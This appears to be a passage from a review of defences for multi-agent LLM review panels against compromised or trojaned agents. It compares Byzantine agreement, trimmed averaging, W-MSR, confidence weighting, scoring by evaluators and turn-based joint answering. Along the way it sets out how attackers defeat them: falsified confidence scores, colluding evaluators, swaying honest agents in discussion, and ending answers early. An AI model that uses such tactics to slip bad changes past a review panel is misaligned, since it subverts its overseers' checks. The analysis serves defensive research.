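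Huang and colleagues also weighted each agent by its remaining balance when training the shared policy. Some tests used 64 agents, 62.5% of them adversaries, with obstacles on 15% of the grid. In these, honest agents' collision rate was 24.0%, compared with 37.1% when the detector flagged agents but no action was taken. This was the largest of 24 improvements, although the tests don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

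One version of the scheme divides the lost deposits among unflagged agents. The detector can flag at most two of the eight agents at once, so when five are adversaries, at least three of them collect a share every round. Even so, there were fewer collisions with sharing than without it in all 24 comparisons.

### Agreement with unidentified attackers

Other rules limit the harm without identifying which agents are compromised. The oldest come from distributed computing, where computers have to act on the same decision without a central aggregator. Each computer collects the votes itself, so a compromised one can send "approve" to some and "reject" to others, and the honest ones can end up with different tallies.

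Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that if messages carry no signatures, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors. A group of three therefore can't withstand even one. Suppose agent A tells agent B "approve", and agent C tells B that A said "reject". Either A told B and C different things or C is lying, and B can't tell which. A fourth member gives B a third report, so B can go with the majority. To withstand more traitors, the members also have to pass on the reports they receive from one another.

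Nine agents can therefore withstand two traitors, but withstanding three takes ten. The method requires many messages. With nine agents and up to two traitors, it takes 400 messages to settle what one agent voted, and 3,600 to settle all nine votes.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. C can no longer invent a vote for A, and if A signs two different votes, B and C can compare them and see the contradiction. A panel with one trusted aggregator needs neither method, because it has only one tally.

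The bound guarantees that honest members will agree and that they will use the vote an honest member actually sent, but not that their decision will be correct. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but did not define what makes a plan bad. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad".

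That argument may suit generals with different opinions about an attack, but it doesn't suit software review, where a back door is harmful even if the panel approves it 5–4. With two compromised agents, the nine-agent panel satisfies the bound and every honest agent sees the same tally, but the panel still makes the wrong decision 14.8% of the time.

### Trimming extreme values

When agents report numbers, an aggregator can discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. Suppose the agents rate how likely a change is to be safe, and the panel approves it if the average is above 0.5. Seven honest agents give 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and two compromised agents both give 1.

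| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest agents only | 0.48 | Reject |
| Average of all nine | 0.59 | Approve |
| Average after removing the two highest and two lowest | 0.53 | Approve |

Removing as many values from each end as there are attackers guarantees a result within the honest range, here 0.3 to 0.7, because any attacker's value that remains has one honest value at or above it and another at or below it. But the attackers still moved the result by 0.05, which was enough to change the decision.

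Trimming never changes the outcome of an approve-or-reject vote, because removing the same number of votes from each end leaves the majority in place. For example, removing two votes from each end of a 5–4 split leaves 3–2.

Networks of robots and sensors use a version without an aggregator, called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). In each round, an agent discards up to *F* of its neighbours' values that are above its own and up to *F* that are below, then moves to an average of the rest. Without this filter, one stubborn member can pull the whole group toward its own value, as in DeGroot's model. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) also notes this weakness. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), W-MSR's main advantage is that no agent has to work out which of its neighbours are misbehaving.

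If the nine agents in the example use W-MSR with *F* = 2 and equal weights, and the attackers stay at 1, the honest agents settle on about 0.525. This meets the definition of "safe" in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), because the honest agents agree and stay within the range of their initial values. But the panel still approves a change that the honest agents alone would have rejected.

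W-MSR also requires a well-connected network. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) cites a theorem that W-MSR works if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than *F* misbehaving neighbours. Nine agents that all hear one another are 5-robust, which is just enough for *F* = 2.

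The same work shows how filtering can fail in a sparser network. Suppose each agent is connected to everyone in its own half of the group and to one agent in the other half. If one half starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, every agent discards the one value that differs from its own, so no agent ever changes its value, even though there are no attackers.

The operator also has to guess *F*. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) raises this problem and suggests the Friedkin–Johnsen model as an alternative, in which each agent is anchored to its initial value. This limits the error even when the network is too sparse for W-MSR. No resilient method, including these two, can guarantee the honest agents' true average.

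### Weighting votes by confidence

Researchers have looked for something to filter or weight in the text that language-model agents exchange. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CP-WBFT, which uses confidence.

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1. In one version, the agent states the score itself. In the other, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity while it writes the answer.
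2. Each agent compares its score with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The researchers tested groups of seven agents, six of which were "Byzantine". With the classifier, the groups answered every question correctly in all the networks tested. When agents stated their own confidence, the groups got 90% to 100% of arithmetic questions right but only 20% to 40% of questions about whether a request was safe.

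These results provide little evidence about attackers, because the Byzantine agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini. Each test used ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. The classifier had learned to predict whether an answer was correct, so the experiment mainly shows that it could pick out one good model among six poor ones.

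A lying agent can easily exploit the version that uses stated confidence. Suppose eight honest agents reject a bad change with a confidence of 0.95, and agent 7 approves it and claims 1.0. Approval wins because it has the higher average confidence, and the honest agents would already have adopted agent 7's answer in the second step. Under a simple majority, a lone attacker makes the panel wrong 5.6% of the time, but under this rule it wins whenever it claims more confidence than anyone else.

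### Scoring answers without a leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which other agents judge each answer. It addresses a weakness in earlier designs where a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A compromised leader can waste repeated rounds, and even an honest leader may win approval for a mediocre answer when a better one was available.

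1. Worker agents answer the question separately.
2. Each evaluator agent scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or its own logic.
3. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and a few extreme scores can't move it far.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

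On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a leader that needed a two-thirds vote and 50 for one that needed a majority. But Jo and Park didn't run the two competing systems; they assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way down the list in the first and halfway down in the second. The comparison shows that a top-ranked answer is better than a middling one. It doesn't include an ordinary vote among the workers. The evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, so some might have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

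To test resistance to attack, Jo and Park took one question and eight honest evaluators, then added compromised evaluators that gave full marks to a compromised worker and zero to everyone else. The system chose a correct answer with up to six compromised evaluators. With seven, it chose the compromised worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. That answer was easy to reject because the researchers had inserted advertisements into it and changed numbers at random.

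The honest evaluators' scores were also unreliable. With one compromised evaluator, a right answer won with 88.2 out of 100, but a wrong one scored 83.0, ahead of two other right answers at 80.4 and 55.6. A subtler attacker might need only a small score increase from its accomplices to win. For a software panel, this design moves the vote from the reviewers to the evaluators, so the operator has to protect the evaluators as carefully as the reviewers.

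### Letting each agent do its own filtering

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticises CP-WBFT for relying on confidence scores that attackers can falsify. The paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), uses the filter from W-MSR and has each agent judge the messages it receives.

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. The agents send their answers to their neighbours, without scores.
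3. Each agent scores every answer it receives.
4. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
5. It revises its answer using the ones that are left, and may also keep its answer unchanged.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers compared the two methods in groups of seven, usually with four strong models, two weak ones and one attacker. The attacker sent a weak model's answer and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows how often a majority vote was right after six rounds when every agent received messages from all the others.

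| Test | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 500 maths problems, small Qwen models | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 maths competition, small Qwen models | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 maths competition, GPT-5.6 Sol with three attackers | 10.0% | 93.3% |

With nine agents, one of them an attacker, SAC scored 86.7% on 30 problems and CP-WBFT 33.3%.

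The criticism of stated confidence is convincing, since one false number was enough to make groups of mostly good models fail. The case for SAC over a plain vote is weaker. In the last test, four of the seven agents were strong and started with the right answer to every problem. A plain vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, so six rounds of SAC made the group slightly worse. SAC also uses far more computing, since nine agents running six rounds make 117 model calls, compared with nine for a sealed vote.

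The attack also favored SAC, because it falsified confidence, which CP-WBFT relies on and SAC ignores. The attacker did not try to write an argument that would fool the agents scoring it. The researchers acknowledge that SAC depends on agents being good judges. An overconfident weak agent can give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

### Writing one answer together

All of these methods struggle when most of the group is compromised, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable for any rule that only counts final answers. If a rule treats all agents and both answers alike, and usually picks the right answer when five of nine agents vote for it, then it usually picks the wrong answer when five vote for the wrong one. It therefore can't protect a panel of nine against both four compromised agents and five. To avoid this limit, a rule has to give some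 agents more weight than others or look at their reasoning.

In the paper's method, the agents take turns adding their reasoning to one unfinished answer, each writing up to 100 tokens (about 75 words) before the next continues. This lets an honest agent correct a mistake before the group commits to it. The group writes several answers this way and takes a majority vote among them.

The researchers tested this with five agents, using five models on six sets of reasoning questions. Compromised agents had an extra line in their prompt saying that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. These are the averages over all 30 combinations of model and question set:

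| Compromised agents out of 5 | Separate answers, majority vote | Answers written in turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 57.4% |

When most of the agents were compromised, accuracy rose sharply, in one case from 0.8% to 89.1%. When only a minority were compromised, accuracy sometimes fell by a lot, which the average doesn't show. With two compromised agents, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 81.2% to 64.1% on one set of maths questions.

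The main weakness of the evidence is that the attackers were mild. Even with three of five agents compromised, a simple majority vote was right 46.2% of the time, which would be impossible if all three had always voted for the same wrong answer. A stronger prompt, which ordered agents to choose the wrong answer, gave a similar pattern, though the size of the gain varied by model.

A separate test on 32 questions, with three of five agents compromised, helps explain the gain. It measured how much each turn changed the log-odds that a clean model gave to the right answer. An honest turn raised them by 0.352 on average and a compromised turn lowered them by only 0.047, so two honest turns easily outweighed three compromised ones.

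In general, if an honest turn helps by *R* and a compromised turn hurts by *D*, the group makes progress on average as long as the compromised share is below

$$\frac{R}{R + D}$$

With the measured averages, this limit is 88%. It would be 50%, the same as for a majority vote, if a determined attacker could do as much harm in a turn as an honest agent does good.

An attacker could also use its turn to state the wrong answer and end the text, since writing stops when any agent ends it. This is an obvious attack, but the tested attackers did not try it. Every agent contributes to every answer, so a single attacker could do this to any answer still unfinished when its turn came. Until someone tests such an attack, a panel of agents with an honest majority has little reason to replace sealed votes with this method.

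### The order in which to add protections

For the software panel, the operator should start with measures that work from the first decision and don't depend on identifying the attacker, rather than with any of these protocols.

Suppose three of the nine agents run a model in which an attacker has planted a trojan, and the panel discusses each change before voting. As in the earlier example, discussion sways 33% of the honest agents that would otherwise have voted correctly. The table adds one measure at a time.

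| Measures in place | Bad change passes |
|---|---|
| None | 85.3% |
| A different, unrelated model for each agent | 55.6% |
| Also count sealed first votes | 5.6% |
| Also require six approvals | 1.0% |
| Also detect the compromised agent and replace it | 0.3% |

1. **Use independent models.** This limits a trojan to one agent. The operator should check on past questions that the models really do make different mistakes, because different suppliers don't guarantee it.
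2. **Seal the votes and count them.** This removes the attacker's influence over its colleagues and its view of how they voted. If the panel has to discuss before it decides, training the agents to resist persuasion is the next best option.
3. **Choose a suitable quorum.** Requiring six approvals also blocks more good changes, so the operator needs a person to review the blocked ones.
4. **Add detection.** It comes last because it needs a record of checked votes to work, and the other measures remove most of the harm an attacker could do while that record builds up.
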